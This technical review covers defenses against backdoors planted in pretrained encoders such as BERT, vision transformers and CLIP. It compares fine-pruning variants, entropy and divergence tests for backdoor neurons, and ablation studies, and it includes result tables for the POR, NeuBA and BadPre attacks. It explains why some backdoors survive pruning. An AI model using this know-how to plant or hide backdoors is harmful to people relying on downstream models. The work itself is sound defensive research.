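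Suppose a defender has the attacker's training set, in which a share ρ of the images are poisoned. In an ordinary neuron, clean and poisoned images produce roughly the same bell-shaped distribution. In a backdoor neuron, the poisoned images form a second bell some distance away. The distribution over the whole set is then a mixture:

(1 − ρ)·N(μ, σ²) + ρ·N(μ̂, σ̂²)

Here N denotes a normal distribution, with mean μ and variance σ² for clean images and μ̂ and σ̂² for poisoned ones. The test scales the neuron's values to a variance of 1 and computes their differential entropy, h = −∫ p(z) log p(z) dz, which measures how spread out a distribution is. A normal distribution has the highest entropy of any distribution with the same variance, so a mixture of two separate normal distributions has lower entropy than a single one.

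For example, suppose a neuron's activations are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1 on clean images, and with mean 10 and variance 1 on poisoned images, and that ρ is 10%. The mixture has a variance of 1 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 10² = 10. Its entropy is about 1.74 nats, with about 1.42 from the spread within each distribution and 0.33 from the uncertainty about which distribution a value came from. Scaling to a variance of 1 subtracts ½·ln 10 = 1.15 and leaves 0.59, compared with 1.42 for an ordinary neuron.

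Zheng and colleagues delete neurons whose entropy is more than three standard deviations below their layer's average for CIFAR-10, or more than four for Tiny-ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, this lowered the attack success rate of a *BadNets* patch from 100% to 0.86%, with no loss of clean accuracy. The weakest result on that dataset was against triggers that imitate reflections, where 8.9% of attacks still succeeded.

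This version requires the attacker's training data, which a user who downloads an encoder doesn't have. Zheng and colleagues offer another version for defenders who have only the model and some clean images. It relies on batch normalization, a component of many image networks that rescales each channel by its mean and variance over a batch of training images. The network stores running averages of these two numbers. If some of the training images were poisoned, the stored averages reflect both clean and poisoned images, and a defender can compare them with the averages on clean images alone.

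The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another. With μ and σ² measured on clean images and μ̃ and σ̃² stored in the network, it is

D = ln(σ̃/σ) + (σ² + (μ − μ̃)²)/(2σ̃²) − ½

In the worked example, the network would have stored a mean of 1 and a variance of 10, which gives D = 1.15 + 0.10 − 0.50 = 0.75. For a neuron unaffected by the trigger, D is close to zero. The method needed only ten clean images to remove three of the attacks that Zheng and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10.

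The method does not carry over to BERT, as Zhu and colleagues point out, because BERT has no batch normalization. BERT uses layer normalization, which computes a mean and variance from each token's own vector and keeps no averages from training, so the weights contain no summary of past activations that a defender could compare with activations on clean text.

The entropy version doesn't have this technical obstacle, but it assumes that a normal neuron's values form a single bell curve, which may fit BERT poorly. A feed-forward neuron that responds to a topic or a grammatical pattern could have two separate groups of values on clean text, and the test would flag it along with the backdoor neurons.

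### What a defender can measure without the trigger

Without triggered texts, only the clean column of the invented example is available. In that column, neurons 1 and 3 both average just below zero and rank near the bottom, although neuron 1 responds to the trigger about 35 times as strongly as neuron 3. Ranking by magnitude instead of signed average puts neuron 3 below neuron 1. Neuron 4 looks like an ordinary working neuron and would be among the last pruned. Liu and colleagues found many neurons in image and speech networks that stay idle on both clean and triggered inputs. A real encoder may also have many such neurons, and they would look the same as neuron 1 on clean data.

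Zhu and colleagues make the same objection to fine-pruning, noting that the neurons with the smallest activations on clean data may not be the ones related to the backdoor. They don't report how many of their trigger-only neurons would rank among the least active on clean text, which would show how well dormancy works as a substitute for identifying those neurons directly.

A defender can try to recover the trigger first. In *A Study of the Attention Abnormality in Trojaned BERTs*, Lyu, Zheng and colleagues (2022) insert 5,486 neutral words one at a time into a fixed set of clean sentences and keep each word that changes the predicted label of 90% of the sentences. The defender could then use each of these candidate triggers to run the full comparison of clean and triggered texts.

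The search requires a finished classifier, which a platform that hosts encoders doesn't have, and a list of ordinary neutral words would probably not include triggers such as ≈ or "cf". A platform might instead try each of the roughly 30,000 tokens in BERT's vocabulary and look for any that move the CLS vector unusually far. The effect should be easy to spot for POR and NeuBA because their triggers override the text so completely, but a search through single tokens could miss a trigger made of several words.

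### Activity at the trigger's own position

Recording activations only at CLS misses neurons that fire only at the trigger's position, where one would expect to find backdoor neurons. A neuron whose key matches the trigger "cf" can fire at the position of "cf" but not at CLS, with attention carrying the signal to CLS. The neurons that fire at CLS in later layers would then be processing a signal that other neurons had already detected.

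There is some evidence that backdoored encoders work this way. *Apple of Sodom* (2022) examines a backdoored sentence encoder in which the CLS position attends strongly to the trigger "cf" in the last four layers, which it never does in the clean encoder. Information from the trigger's position can therefore enter CLS late, after several earlier layers may have processed it at that position.

The clean copy of the text has no token at the trigger's position, so to measure there, a researcher can put a harmless rare word in the same place and compare the activations for the two words. Another option is to take each neuron's highest activation over all positions, although this maximum will pick up more chance variation in long texts.

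For POR, the encoder's final outputs can't replace this measurement. Shen and colleagues train every final vector except CLS, including the trigger's own, to stay close to a clean BERT's, so any special processing of the trigger at its own position should be visible only in the layers below. Zhu and colleagues recorded only the first token, so their 1,209 to 2,065 neurons are not a full count of the feed-forward neurons that respond to the trigger, and the true number could be considerably higher.

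### Responding and causing

A neuron can respond to the trigger without contributing to the backdoor. This is especially likely with POR and NeuBA, which push the CLS vector to values it never takes on ordinary texts. Once early layers start to move the vector, every later block receives an unusual input. Some of its neurons will fire for that reason alone, and deleting them might change nothing. The trigger-only neurons probably include some that help move the vector and some that only react to the move, and counting them does not distinguish the two groups.

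An ablation test can show whether a backdoor depends on a particular neuron. The researcher runs triggered texts through the network with that neuron's activation replaced by a fixed value, and measures how much of the backdoor's effect disappears. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of methods for analyzing language models, describes ablation as a way to establish whether a component is causally necessary.

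Zheng and colleagues define a backdoor neuron by such a test. Let L_bd(F) be the average loss of model F on triggered inputs, measured against their correct labels. The loss is high when the backdoor works. The sensitivity of neuron i is

α_i = L_bd(F) − L_bd(F without neuron i)

and a backdoor neuron is one for which α_i exceeds a chosen threshold. In their image classifiers this sensitivity correlated strongly with the entropy and divergence scores, so there the neurons that responded were largely the ones that mattered.

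If an encoder doesn't have a classifier yet, there are no labels to compute this loss from. A researcher could instead measure how far the trigger moves the CLS vector and check whether removing the neuron shrinks that distance. Testing every feed-forward neuron in BERT-base on 1,000 triggered texts would take about 37 million runs, so it would make sense to start with the neurons that respond most to the trigger.

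The right replacement value for an activation depends on the neuron's average on clean text. Zero works for neuron 1, whose activation is close to zero on clean text. Neuron 4 averages 1.0 on clean text, and the trigger lowers it to −0.1. Setting it to zero would barely change it, but setting it to 1.0 would undo the trigger's effect. Because deleting a neuron sets its activation to zero, it cannot remove a backdoor that works by suppressing neurons.

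Backdoor neurons can also be redundant. If either of two neurons is enough to carry the trigger's signal, removing only one has no effect, so testing them one at a time suggests that neither is part of the backdoor. Researchers therefore need to remove groups of neurons as well as single ones. They also need to compare the result with removing the same number of random neurons from the same layers, since general damage to the network can also lower attack success.

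The reverse experiment tests whether a component is sufficient to produce the backdoor's effect. The researcher copies the component's activation from a triggered run into a clean run and checks whether the effect appears. This is a form of activation patching, which *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* uses to measure how much of the difference between two inputs a component carries.

The clearest evidence that the parts of a model that respond to a trigger can differ from those that cause the backdoor behavior comes from text generators. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) study models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that continue an English text in French or German after a Latin trigger. They examine features rather than single neurons. Features are directions in the activation space that a second network, a sparse autoencoder, learns to identify. They measure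 how well each feature detects the trigger by its F1 score, which is 1 if the feature fires on every triggered prompt and on none of the controls. The controls include ordinary translation requests, to exclude features that simply respond to French or German.

In layer 15 of the larger model, Antoun and colleagues found perfect detectors of the French trigger in the attention output, the feed-forward output and the residual stream, which is the running vector that both outputs are added to. Only the residual stream gave them much control over the behavior. In their strongest run, removing selected features there lowered the share of triggered prompts that the model continued in French from 82% to 3%. Removing the candidate features from the attention output had no effect.

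In the last layer, the top French feature fired on 95% of triggered prompts, but removing the selected features did not reduce the share of French continuations, which was 71% before removal and 77% after. Antoun and colleagues conclude that earlier layers determine the output language and that these features only reflect it.

In the German case, the features were necessary for the triggered behavior but not sufficient to produce it. Removing features from the residual stream in layer 15 lowered the share of German continuations from 92% to zero. Adding a feature to prompts without the trigger, one layer at a time, produced German at most 1% of the time. The researchers suggest that the model saw too little German in training for one direction to be enough.

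The signal that causes a backdoor's output can also be hard to detect. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) traces the French trigger through the same 8-billion-parameter model. Simple classifiers trained to identify the current language from the activations still predict English through the middle and later layers, although the signal that will produce French is already passing through those layers. A search for neurons that respond in an expected way would miss such a signal.

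These results come from text-generating models whose backdoors redirect an ability the model already has. POR and NeuBA train an encoder to output an arbitrary vector when the trigger is present, so the encoder's components may contribute to the backdoor differently than those of the generative models do.

Ablation has been less decisive when applied to whole modules. In *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, Lamparth and Reuel (2023) planted a backdoor that makes small three-layer generators switch from positive to negative words after a trigger. They replaced the output of one attention or feed-forward module at a time with its average over inputs without the trigger. Negative words had made up 23% to 35% of the model's top ten predictions, and replacing any of the three feed-forward modules removed them all. Replacing the first attention module also removed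 them, but it made the output incoherent.

Lamparth and Reuel then tried patching in activations from clean inputs but got no clear results, because the replacement seemed to disrupt the model too much. Both problems are less likely with single neurons, since each contributes only a small part of a module's output.

Lyu and colleagues ran the closest test on BERT itself, using attention heads, each of which computes one pattern of attention. When they removed the heads whose attention moves to the trigger, accuracy on triggered texts rose by 31 percentage points on IMDB, 23 on SST-2, 32 on Yelp and 22 on Amazon reviews. These heads therefore contribute to the backdoor. But the attack had succeeded on at least 96.8% of triggered texts before the removal, so the model still misclassified most of them afterwards. The backdoors were also task-specific, and the attacker controlled both the encoder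 and the classifier.

Nobody appears to have published the corresponding test for feed-forward neurons in a POR, NeuBA or BadPre encoder, which is to delete the trigger-only neurons and see whether the attack stops. Zhu and colleagues had everything they needed to run it but did not. The published pruning experiments on these encoders prune neurons that are dormant on clean text. When such pruning weakens an attack, it may have removed either the neurons carrying the backdoor or enough of the network to disrupt a backdoor located elsewhere.

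## Adapting fine-pruning to transformer feed-forward layers

Fine-pruning BERT takes only a few lines of code, but research groups differ on how to measure neuron activity, which token and layers to measure it in, and whether to prune before or after the user's fine-tuning.

### The procedure

1. Collect N clean texts x_1, …, x_N, from the downstream task if it is known.
2. Run each text through the encoder and record the activation h_i of every feed-forward neuron after GELU, usually at the CLS token.
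3. Average the recordings: ā_i = (1/N) Σ_n h_i(x_n).
4. Sort the neurons by ā_i, either within each layer or across all layers together, and select the k lowest.
5. For each selected neuron, set its row w_i of W1 and its bias b1_i to zero.
6. Fine-tune the remaining network on clean, labeled data from the downstream task.

After step 5, the neuron's input to GELU is 0·x + 0 = 0 for every text, so its output is GELU(0) = 0. If the row were zeroed but not the bias, the neuron would still output a constant. With a bias of 1, for example, it would output GELU(1) ≈ 0.84 at every position of every text, and the block would always add 0.84·u_i.

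Step 6 can bring a deleted neuron back. Write g for the gradient of the loss with respect to the block's output. The slope of GELU at zero is ½, so the gradient for the zeroed row is

∂L/∂w_i = ½·(g·u_i)·x

which is generally not zero as long as u_i is intact. (Standard software sets the slope of ReLU at zero to zero, so a ReLU neuron in the same state would stay silent.) The revived neuron learns a new row from clean text, so it has no particular reason to recognize the trigger. To rule out revival, the defender can zero u_i as well. The gradient for w_i then vanishes because u_i is zero, and the gradient for u_i vanishes because the activation is zero. Alternatively, the defender can hold the activation at zero with a fixed mask. Zhu and colleagues describe zeroing only the weights and biases of the first matrix, so some of their pruned neurons may have grown back during fine-tuning.

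### What "dormant" means under GELU

GELU has no range of inputs over which its output is exactly zero, so the defender has to rank BERT's neurons by their activation on clean inputs and choose a cutoff below which they count as "dormant".

The ranking depends on whether the defender averages the signed activations or their absolute values. Suppose a neuron outputs 0.6 on a fifth of the clean texts and −0.15 on the rest. Its signed average is 0.2 × 0.6 − 0.8 × 0.15 = 0, the same as for a neuron that never responds, but its average absolute activation is 0.24. A defender who ranks by signed average would prune this neuron early, even though it may be useful on a fifth of the texts. GELU never falls below about −0.17, so a neuron's two averages can differ by at most 0.34. The choice therefore matters mainly for neurons with small averages, which are pruned first.

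Whether the defender records values before or after GELU matters even more. If a neuron's input to GELU is −3 on every clean text, its output is about −0.004, which makes it one of the least active neurons in the layer. Ranked by the absolute value of its input, it would be one of the most active. One would expect a backdoor neuron to follow this pattern, with an input far below zero until the trigger raises it. Shen and colleagues, who tested pruning against their own POR attack, avoid the problem by ranking neurons by their activation after GELU and then removing them before it.

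The choice of token at which the defender measures activation is another source of error. Zhu and colleagues use the average activation at the first token, CLS, but pruning a neuron removes its output at every position. A neuron that processes ordinary words but is inactive at CLS would look dormant in this ranking. This is probably most common in the early layers, where the CLS representation contains little information from the text. Averaging over all tokens would protect such neurons, but it would also understate the activity of neurons that matter only at CLS.

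### Where, when and how much to prune

Zhang and colleagues, who introduced NeuBA, prune after fine-tuning. They measure the outputs of both the attention and the feed-forward sublayers, delete some of the dormant ones, and fine-tune again on the downstream task. "Output neurons" most naturally means the 768 numbers that a sublayer produces for each token, rather than the 3,072 hidden units. Deleting an output removes one row of W2, and with it the effect of all 3,072 hidden units on that output, so the method is imprecise if a few hidden units carry the backdoor.

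Outputs are also harder to rank because they do not pass through an activation function. An output that varies between −2 and 2 can average zero while carrying a lot of information. Zhang and colleagues do not specify whether they use signed or absolute values.

Shen and colleagues delete hidden units in growing proportions and plot the effect on the triggers and on clean accuracy. *SynGhost* (2024), which presents a later attack that uses sentence structure as its trigger, runs a similar test. It removes up to about half the neurons in each layer's feed-forward block, in order of their activation on clean samples. Neither paper specifies whether the pruning comes before or after fine-tuning. The steep loss of task accuracy in both suggests that pruning came after fine-tuning and that no further training repaired the damage.

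Zhu and colleagues, who take the platform's position, prune before fine-tuning. They rank neurons on their general text and test three sizes:

- **Last layer:** all 3,072 neurons in the last feed-forward block.
- **Moderate:** 3,072 × 4 = 12,288 neurons from all layers, a third of the total.
- **Aggressive:** 3,072 × 6 = 18,432 neurons, or half, for the POR and BadPre encoders, and 3,072 × 8 = 24,576, or two thirds, for the NeuBA encoders.

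Like the 2018 recipe, the last-layer version prunes only the final layer, but it deletes every neuron in the feed-forward block instead of using the ranking to choose which to remove. The block then adds the same constant vector to every token. This tests whether the attack needs the last feed-forward block at all, but it can't show how well dormancy identifies backdoor neurons.

In the other two versions, Zhu and colleagues do no further pretraining between pruning and fine-tuning, so the user's fine-tuning has to repair the damage.

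*Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions* (2024), a study of backdoors in code-completion models, prunes far less. It ranks neurons by activity on 20,000 clean code samples, deletes the least active 4% or 8%, and then fine-tunes on 3 gigabytes of clean code. With so little pruning and so much retraining, any resulting protection is hard to attribute to the pruning.

| Design | What it deletes | When | How much |
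|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | outputs of attention and feed-forward sublayers | after fine-tuning | 10% to 60%, chosen for each dataset |
| Shen and colleagues | feed-forward neurons | probably after fine-tuning | growing shares, to at least 50% |
| *SynGhost* | feed-forward neurons in each layer | probably after fine-tuning | growing shares, to about 50% |
| Zhu and colleagues, last layer | the whole last feed-forward block | before fine-tuning | 8.3% |
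| Zhu and colleagues, moderate | feed-forward neurons in all layers | before fine-tuning | 33.3% |
| Zhu and colleagues, aggressive | feed-forward neurons in all layers | before fine-tuning | 50% or 66.7% |
| *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions* | least active neurons of a code model | after training on poisoned code | 4% or 8% |

The percentages refer to different units, so they are only roughly comparable. In the 2018 image and speech networks, attack success dropped only after pruning removed 68% to 82% of the layer's channels. None of the sizes these groups specify reaches that range. Transformers may have a smaller share of idle neurons, in which case the attack would weaken earlier, but the 2018 results are no reason to expect that deleting 4% would weaken it much.

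Some of these sizes also depend on information a defender would not have. Zhang and colleagues searched ratios from 10% to 60% for the one that best resisted NeuBA while preserving clean performance, and measuring resistance requires the triggers. Zhu and colleagues pruned more neurons from the NeuBA encoders than from the others, although a platform would not know which attack it was facing. Both sets of figures are best read as what pruning can achieve with a well-chosen size. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* uses a rule a real defender could follow. It tries ratios from 10% to 95%, takes the largest one that keeps the clean score within its 2.5% limit, and then fine-tunes for two passes over 1,000 clean samples.

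Pruning after fine-tuning seems to be the easier option where it is available. *Pruning Bert on Task MNLI*, a tutorial for the neural network compression toolkit NNI, does not address backdoors. It reports that, in the developers' experience, pruning a fine-tuned BERT gives better final performance than pruning the pretrained model directly. A likely reason is that a ranking made on the fine-tuned model reflects the one task that matters to the user.

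### A worked example with six neurons

The following invented block has six feed-forward neurons, already sorted by their average activation on clean text:

| Neuron | Clean average | Average with trigger | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 2.10 | +2.05 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 1.80 | +1.40 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 6 | 1.30 | 1.25 | −0.05 |

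The trigger adds 2.05 + 1.40 = 3.45 of activation in total, 59% of it in neuron 3 and 41% in neuron 4. The defender sees only the clean column. Pruning a third of the block removes neurons 1 and 2 and leaves the backdoor unchanged. Pruning half also removes neuron 3 but leaves neuron 4 and its 41% of the added activation.

To delete neuron 4, the defender has to prune four of the six neurons. This removes 0.47 of the block's 2.67 units of clean activation, or 17.6%, whereas pruning only neurons 1 to 3 removes 0.07 units, or 2.6%. The defender can find no reason in the clean column to make the fourth deletion.

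Removing 59% of the trigger's added activation may lower attack success by more or less than 59%, or not at all. Suppose the added activation pushes the CLS vector 10 units towards the attacker's class, with each neuron contributing in proportion to its change. Deleting neuron 3 leaves a push of about 4 units, which is enough to flip a sentence 3 units from the boundary between the classes but not one 5 units away. If most sentences lie within 4 units, attack success will hardly change. In a real encoder, the push also depends on the columns u_i and on the later layers.

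Fine-tuning may not remove backdoor behavior that pruning missed. Neuron 4 is active on clean text, so fine-tuning can change its weights, but clean examples do not directly penalize its response to the trigger.

Iwahana and colleagues contrast dormancy with the trigger-activated change, which is the difference between a neuron's activations with and without the trigger. In this example, ranking neurons by that change would put neurons 3 and 4 first. The change is hard to estimate from clean data, and they note that earlier methods identify only a limited share of the neurons with large changes. Other criteria don't rely on inactivity. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) includes gradient-based pruning, which lowered the rate at which a sentence-structure trigger flipped labels on SST-2 from 41.7% with fine-tuning alone to 31.7%.

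### Whether to prune attention as well

A backdoor could also use the attention layers, and Zhang and colleagues prune both kinds of sublayer. The most direct comparison of the two choices comes from work on tables rather than text. In *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data*, Pleiter, Tajalli and colleagues (2023) planted a backdoor in FT-Transformer, which treats each column of a table as a token. The model predicts the type of tree cover on patches of forest, and the trigger is an unusual value in a single column.

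Pleiter and colleagues expected attention to matter little for this trigger, because recognizing one odd value requires no information from other columns. They therefore deleted only feed-forward outputs, in increasing order of activation on clean data, and continued until the backdoor was gone. This took half of the outputs. They then fine-tuned on 20,000 clean rows, a fifth of which they set aside for validation:

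| Stage | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 95.4% | 99.7% |
| After pruning | 70.2% | 1.7% |
| After fine-tuning | 92.1% | 4.2% |

When they also pruned the self-attention layers, clean accuracy had fallen twice as much by the time the backdoor disappeared. They took this as confirmation that attention contributes little to the backdoor.

The result is a good reason not to prune attention outputs in this network, but it does not show where the backdoor is. Attention outputs may be more important to the normal task, so that deleting them reduces accuracy more whether or not they carry the trigger's signal. Deleting attention outputs alone and measuring attack success would have been a more direct test. The argument about the single column is also limited, because FT-Transformer makes its prediction from a CLS token. Attention still has to carry the signal from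 the triggered column to that token, even if a feed-forward neuron recognizes the trigger.

Attention probably plays a larger role in a text encoder. Shen and colleagues plotted the attention in a POR-backdoored BERT for a sentence containing the trigger "uw", which BERT splits into the tokens "u" and "##w". In layers 7 to 12, CLS attended strongly to "u", which it did not do in a clean BERT. Yet inserting "u" alone never produced the target vector, even when they repeated it many times. In the first three layers, "u" attended to "##w", which suggests that the encoder uses attention first to combine the trigger's tokens and later to pass the signal to CLS.

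Even so, a defense may not have to prune attention. If the signal also has to pass through feed-forward neurons, deleting those neurons blocks the signal. If attention and the residual connections can move the CLS vector far enough on their own, feed-forward pruning will fail however many neurons it removes. Attention maps are not enough to determine which is the case, because they show which tokens a token attends to, not what the layers do with the information.

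*Defense against Backdoor Attack on Pre-trained Language Models* (2024) prunes whole attention heads instead of feed-forward neurons and normalizes the attention that remains. BERT-base has only 144 heads, 12 in each layer, so this is much coarser than choosing among its 36,864 feed-forward neurons. However, it targets attention, which a trigger needs to reach CLS.

### The same method in vision transformers

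A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats each one as a token. Its layers have the same design as BERT's, including the GELU feed-forward block, and many versions also classify from a CLS token, so the same pruning procedure can be applied using images instead of text. Zhu and colleagues applied their pruning variants to a NeuBA-backdoored vision transformer, ranking its neurons with 50,000 ImageNet photographs. They did the same for the image encoder of CLIP, which matches pictures with captions, using 10,000 photographs from another collection. *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025) nevertheless notes a lack of pruning defenses designed specifically for vision transformers, and reports preliminary results with its own method.

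*DF-LoGiT* (Shen, Cai and colleagues, 2026), an attack paper, gives the most detailed description of the procedure. The attack plants a backdoor by editing a model's weights, without any training. The backdoor activates when at least two of three small patterns appear in an image. One feed-forward neuron in the first block detects the combination, and another in the last block pushes the prediction towards the attacker's class.

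They tested fine-pruning on DeiT-Small, which has 12 blocks of 1,536 feed-forward neurons, or 18,432 in total. They ranked all the neurons in a single list by mean absolute activation at the CLS token and deleted them in batches of 0.5%. After each batch they measured clean accuracy on separate images, and they stopped once it had fallen by more than 4 percentage points. This took seven batches, or 644 neurons, which is 3.5% of the total. They then ran one pass of fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues delete far more, between a third and two thirds, and the difference comes partly from the stopping rule, which uses accuracy measured before fine-tuning could restore it.

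Pruning removed neither backdoor neuron. They ranked 1,535th and 1,523rd out of 1,536 in their blocks, counting from the least active. Shen, Cai and colleagues conclude that the neurons are highly active on clean images, so a search for dormant neurons misses them.

Their measurement allows another explanation. As they describe it, they record the output of the first matrix, before GELU. They also design both neurons to stay off until enough of the patterns are present, which under GELU requires a clearly negative input on clean images. Such a neuron has a large absolute value before GELU and an output close to zero after it. If this happened, the two neurons were dormant in the usual sense, and a ranking based on values after GELU might have placed them among the first to delete.

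## How well pruning removes task-agnostic backdoors

Two groups pruned BERT encoders carrying the NeuBA backdoor and tested them on the same movie-review task, SST-2. In one study, the attack's success rate fell to about 10%. In the other, the best trigger still worked 66% of the time after the researchers deleted two thirds of the feed-forward neurons. Results on other attacks and tasks also range from nearly complete removal to no effect.

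The low figure comes from Zhang and colleagues and the high one from Zhu and colleagues. Zhao and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, which they released in December 2025 and revised in 2026. In *Backdoor in the Loop*, Xu, Hua and Xiao (2026) pruned E5, a text encoder that search systems use to match questions with passages. The table lists the main results, with slashes between attacks that share a row. POR-1 and POR-2 are the two versions of the POR attack, which differ in how they choose target vectors.

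| Test | Pruning | Attack | Measure | No defense | After pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 10% to 60% of outputs, after fine-tuning | NeuBA | ASR for positive / negative class, SST-2 | 100.0 / 93.0% | 8.7 / 12.5% |
| Zhu and colleagues | last feed-forward block, before fine-tuning | POR / BadPre / NeuBA | maximum ASR, SST-2 | 100 / 99.3 / 100% | 100 / 22.0 / 100% |
| Zhu and colleagues | a third of feed-forward neurons, before fine-tuning | POR / BadPre / NeuBA | maximum ASR, SST-2 | 100 / 99.3 / 100% | 98.0 / 49.6 / 100% |
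| Zhu and colleagues | half (two thirds for NeuBA), before fine-tuning | POR / BadPre / NeuBA | maximum ASR, SST-2 | 100 / 99.3 / 100% | 63.6 / 19.6 / 65.9% |
| Zhao and colleagues | low-activation neurons, share not given | NeuBA / POR-1 / POR-2 | ASR, average of nine tasks | 45.2 / 90.3 / 91.0% | 17.7 / 54.0 / 45.6% |
| Xu and colleagues | smallest 30% of weights, then fine-tuning | retrieval backdoor | drop in answer quality (F1), HotpotQA | 28.4 points | 28.6 points |

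### Pruning a classifier after fine-tuning

After pruning and retraining the classifier, Zhang and colleagues measured the success rate separately for each class the attacker might want. They also tested attention distillation, in which a teacher network guides further training of the backdoored network on clean data. The last row below comes from an attack on a BERT without a backdoor, in which the attacker searches for tokens that happen to fool the model:

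| | SST-2 positive | SST-2 negative | OLID offensive | OLID inoffensive | Enron spam | Enron not spam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuBA, no defense | 100.0% | 93.0% | 99.9% | 91.9% | 99.2% | 92.5% |
| NeuBA, fine-pruning | 8.7% | 12.5% | 9.3% | 44.6% | 2.1% | 2.0% |
| NeuBA, attention distillation | 100.0% | 99.7% | 10.7% | 62.6% | 100.0% | 98.6% |
| No backdoor, searched tokens | 13.0% | 6.3% | 8.5% | 30.4% | 1.8% | 1.1% |

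The last row shows roughly how low a defense could bring these rates. Fine-pruning comes close on Enron and SST-2, but on OLID the trigger still made the classifier label 44.6% of offensive tweets inoffensive. Much of that is ordinary error, since the searched tokens produced a rate of 30.4% without any backdoor, and the clean BERT that Zhao and colleagues tested had a rate of 30.9% on the same dataset. The backdoor's remaining effect is therefore probably closer to 14 percentage points than to 45.

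Attention distillation is also a partial control for the extra training that follows pruning. It left the attack intact on SST-2 and Enron, so further training on clean data does not seem to be enough on those datasets, and the deletions probably mattered. On OLID, distillation alone lowered the rate for one of the two classes from 99.9% to 10.7%, so pruning may have contributed less to removing the backdoor for that class.

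Zhang and colleagues' method of assigning labels to triggers could make the defense look somewhat better than it is. They count an attack as successful only if it produces the class that the trigger produces on its own. Du and colleagues found that a trigger can produce a different class inside a text. If pruning makes such mismatches more common, some successful attacks go uncounted.

### Pruning the encoder before fine-tuning

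For their test of the platform's position, Zhu and colleagues used the backdoored encoders that the creators of the three attacks had released, and added a NeuBA version of RoBERTa, an encoder with the same layer design as BERT but a longer pretraining. For each trigger they took the class with the highest success rate, which avoids the labeling problem. The figures below are for the most successful trigger:

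| Encoder | Dataset | No defense | Last block | A third | Half or two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POR, BERT | SST-2 | 100% | 100% | 98.0% | 63.6% |
| | HSOL | 99.9% | 100% | 7.4% | 5.9% |
| | AG News | 97.4% | 98.0% | 7.1% | 6.7% |
| BadPre, BERT | SST-2 | 99.3% | 22.0% | 49.6% | 19.6% |
| | HSOL | 99.0% | 83.3% | 12.5% | 5.5% |
| | AG News | 98.8% | 48.0% | 49.2% | 4.7% |
| NeuBA, BERT | SST-2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 65.9% |
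| | HSOL | 100% | 100% | 88.3% | 7.5% |
| | AG News | 99.6% | 98.7% | 70.7% | 7.8% |
| NeuBA, RoBERTa | SST-2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 73.5% |
| | HSOL | 100% | 100% | 100% | 27.9% |
| | AG News | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.2% |

The last column means half of the neurons for POR and BadPre and two thirds for NeuBA.

Clearing the last feed-forward block had almost no effect on POR and NeuBA, presumably because earlier layers had already shifted the CLS vector far enough for the attacks to work. The original version of fine-pruning, which prunes only the final layer, would therefore fail against them however well it ranked the neurons.

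BadPre behaved differently, and the more effective pruning method differed between SST-2 and HSOL. On SST-2, clearing the last block (a twelfth of the neurons) lowered its maximum ASR to 22.0%, while pruning a third of all neurons left 49.6%. Pruning more neurons can be less effective because the ranking runs across all layers and can leave many neurons in the last block untouched. On HSOL the order reversed, with 83.3% after clearing the last block and 12.5% after pruning a third. The importance of the last block therefore seems to depend on the downstream task or on chance in fine-tuning.

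The differences between datasets are even larger for POR. After pruning removed a third of the encoder's neurons, the best trigger fooled the fine-tuned classifier 98.0% of the time on SST-2, but only 7.4% on HSOL and 7.1% on AG News. Only the fine-tuning data and the test texts differed. A platform that checked its pruned encoder on hate speech and news topics would have declared the backdoor gone, and a user who then built a sentiment classifier would have inherited it almost intact.

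Ordinary classification errors explain part of the difference. In a two-class task, the overall error rate is a weighted average of the two classes' error rates, so the higher of the two is at least as large as the overall rate. SST-2 accuracy was about 90% after the heaviest pruning of the POR encoder, so even a harmless trigger would have a measured ASR of about 10% or more. In AG News, which has four classes of equal size, errors at the same overall rate would be spread over three wrong classes, and the average rate for a class would be only about 3%. This effect is far too small to explain the whole gap between 98% and 7%.

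### How one encoder can be safe for one task and unsafe for another

A small model of the classifier shows how such a gap can arise. Suppose pruning weakens the backdoor without removing it, so that the trigger moves the CLS vector only part of the way from its clean value x to some fixed vector v:

x_triggered = (1 − λ)·x + λ·v

With λ = 1 the trigger overrides the text completely, and with λ = 0 it has no effect. In a two-class task, the classifier computes a score s(x) = d·x + β and chooses the class by the sign. The score of the triggered text is then

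s(x_triggered) = (1 − λ)·s(x) + λ·s(v)

Let a text have a clean score of −m and let v have a score of +V. The trigger changes the label when λ·V > (1 − λ)·m, or

λ > m / (m + V)

In a task where V is three times m, the trigger works whenever λ exceeds 0.25, but in a task where V equals m, λ must exceed 0.5. If all texts had about the same margin m, a pruned encoder with λ = 0.4 would let the trigger work on every text in the first task and on none in the second. V and m vary between tasks because the classifier learns d and β anew for each one. Fine-tuning may also change λ by a different amount in each task.

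In this model, pruning can change the vector v that triggered texts produce without removing the backdoor. If all triggered texts now map to some other fixed vector, the classifier still assigns that vector to one of the classes, and the attacker can find out which by querying the classifier. A defense therefore has to make the output depend on the text again. This makes a task-agnostic backdoor harder to break than one whose trigger must produce a particular label, because any sufficiently consistent change in the output is useful to the attacker.

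Such a model predicts sharp thresholds, which only loosely fits the fall from 98.0% to 63.6% on SST-2. Real texts have different margins, so the success rate should fall gradually as λ shrinks. None of these studies reports the distance between clean and triggered CLS vectors after pruning, which would show how much of the backdoor's shift remained.

The same method gave equally uneven results on image encoders. In a vision transformer with the NeuBA backdoor, the heaviest pruning that Zhu and colleagues tried left a maximum ASR of 99.1% on waste sorting, 100% on cats and dogs, 58.3% on traffic signs and 74.9% on CIFAR-10. They planted a similar backdoor themselves in CLIP's image encoder, where the corresponding rates were 16.9%, 28.3%, 7.1% and 11.2%.

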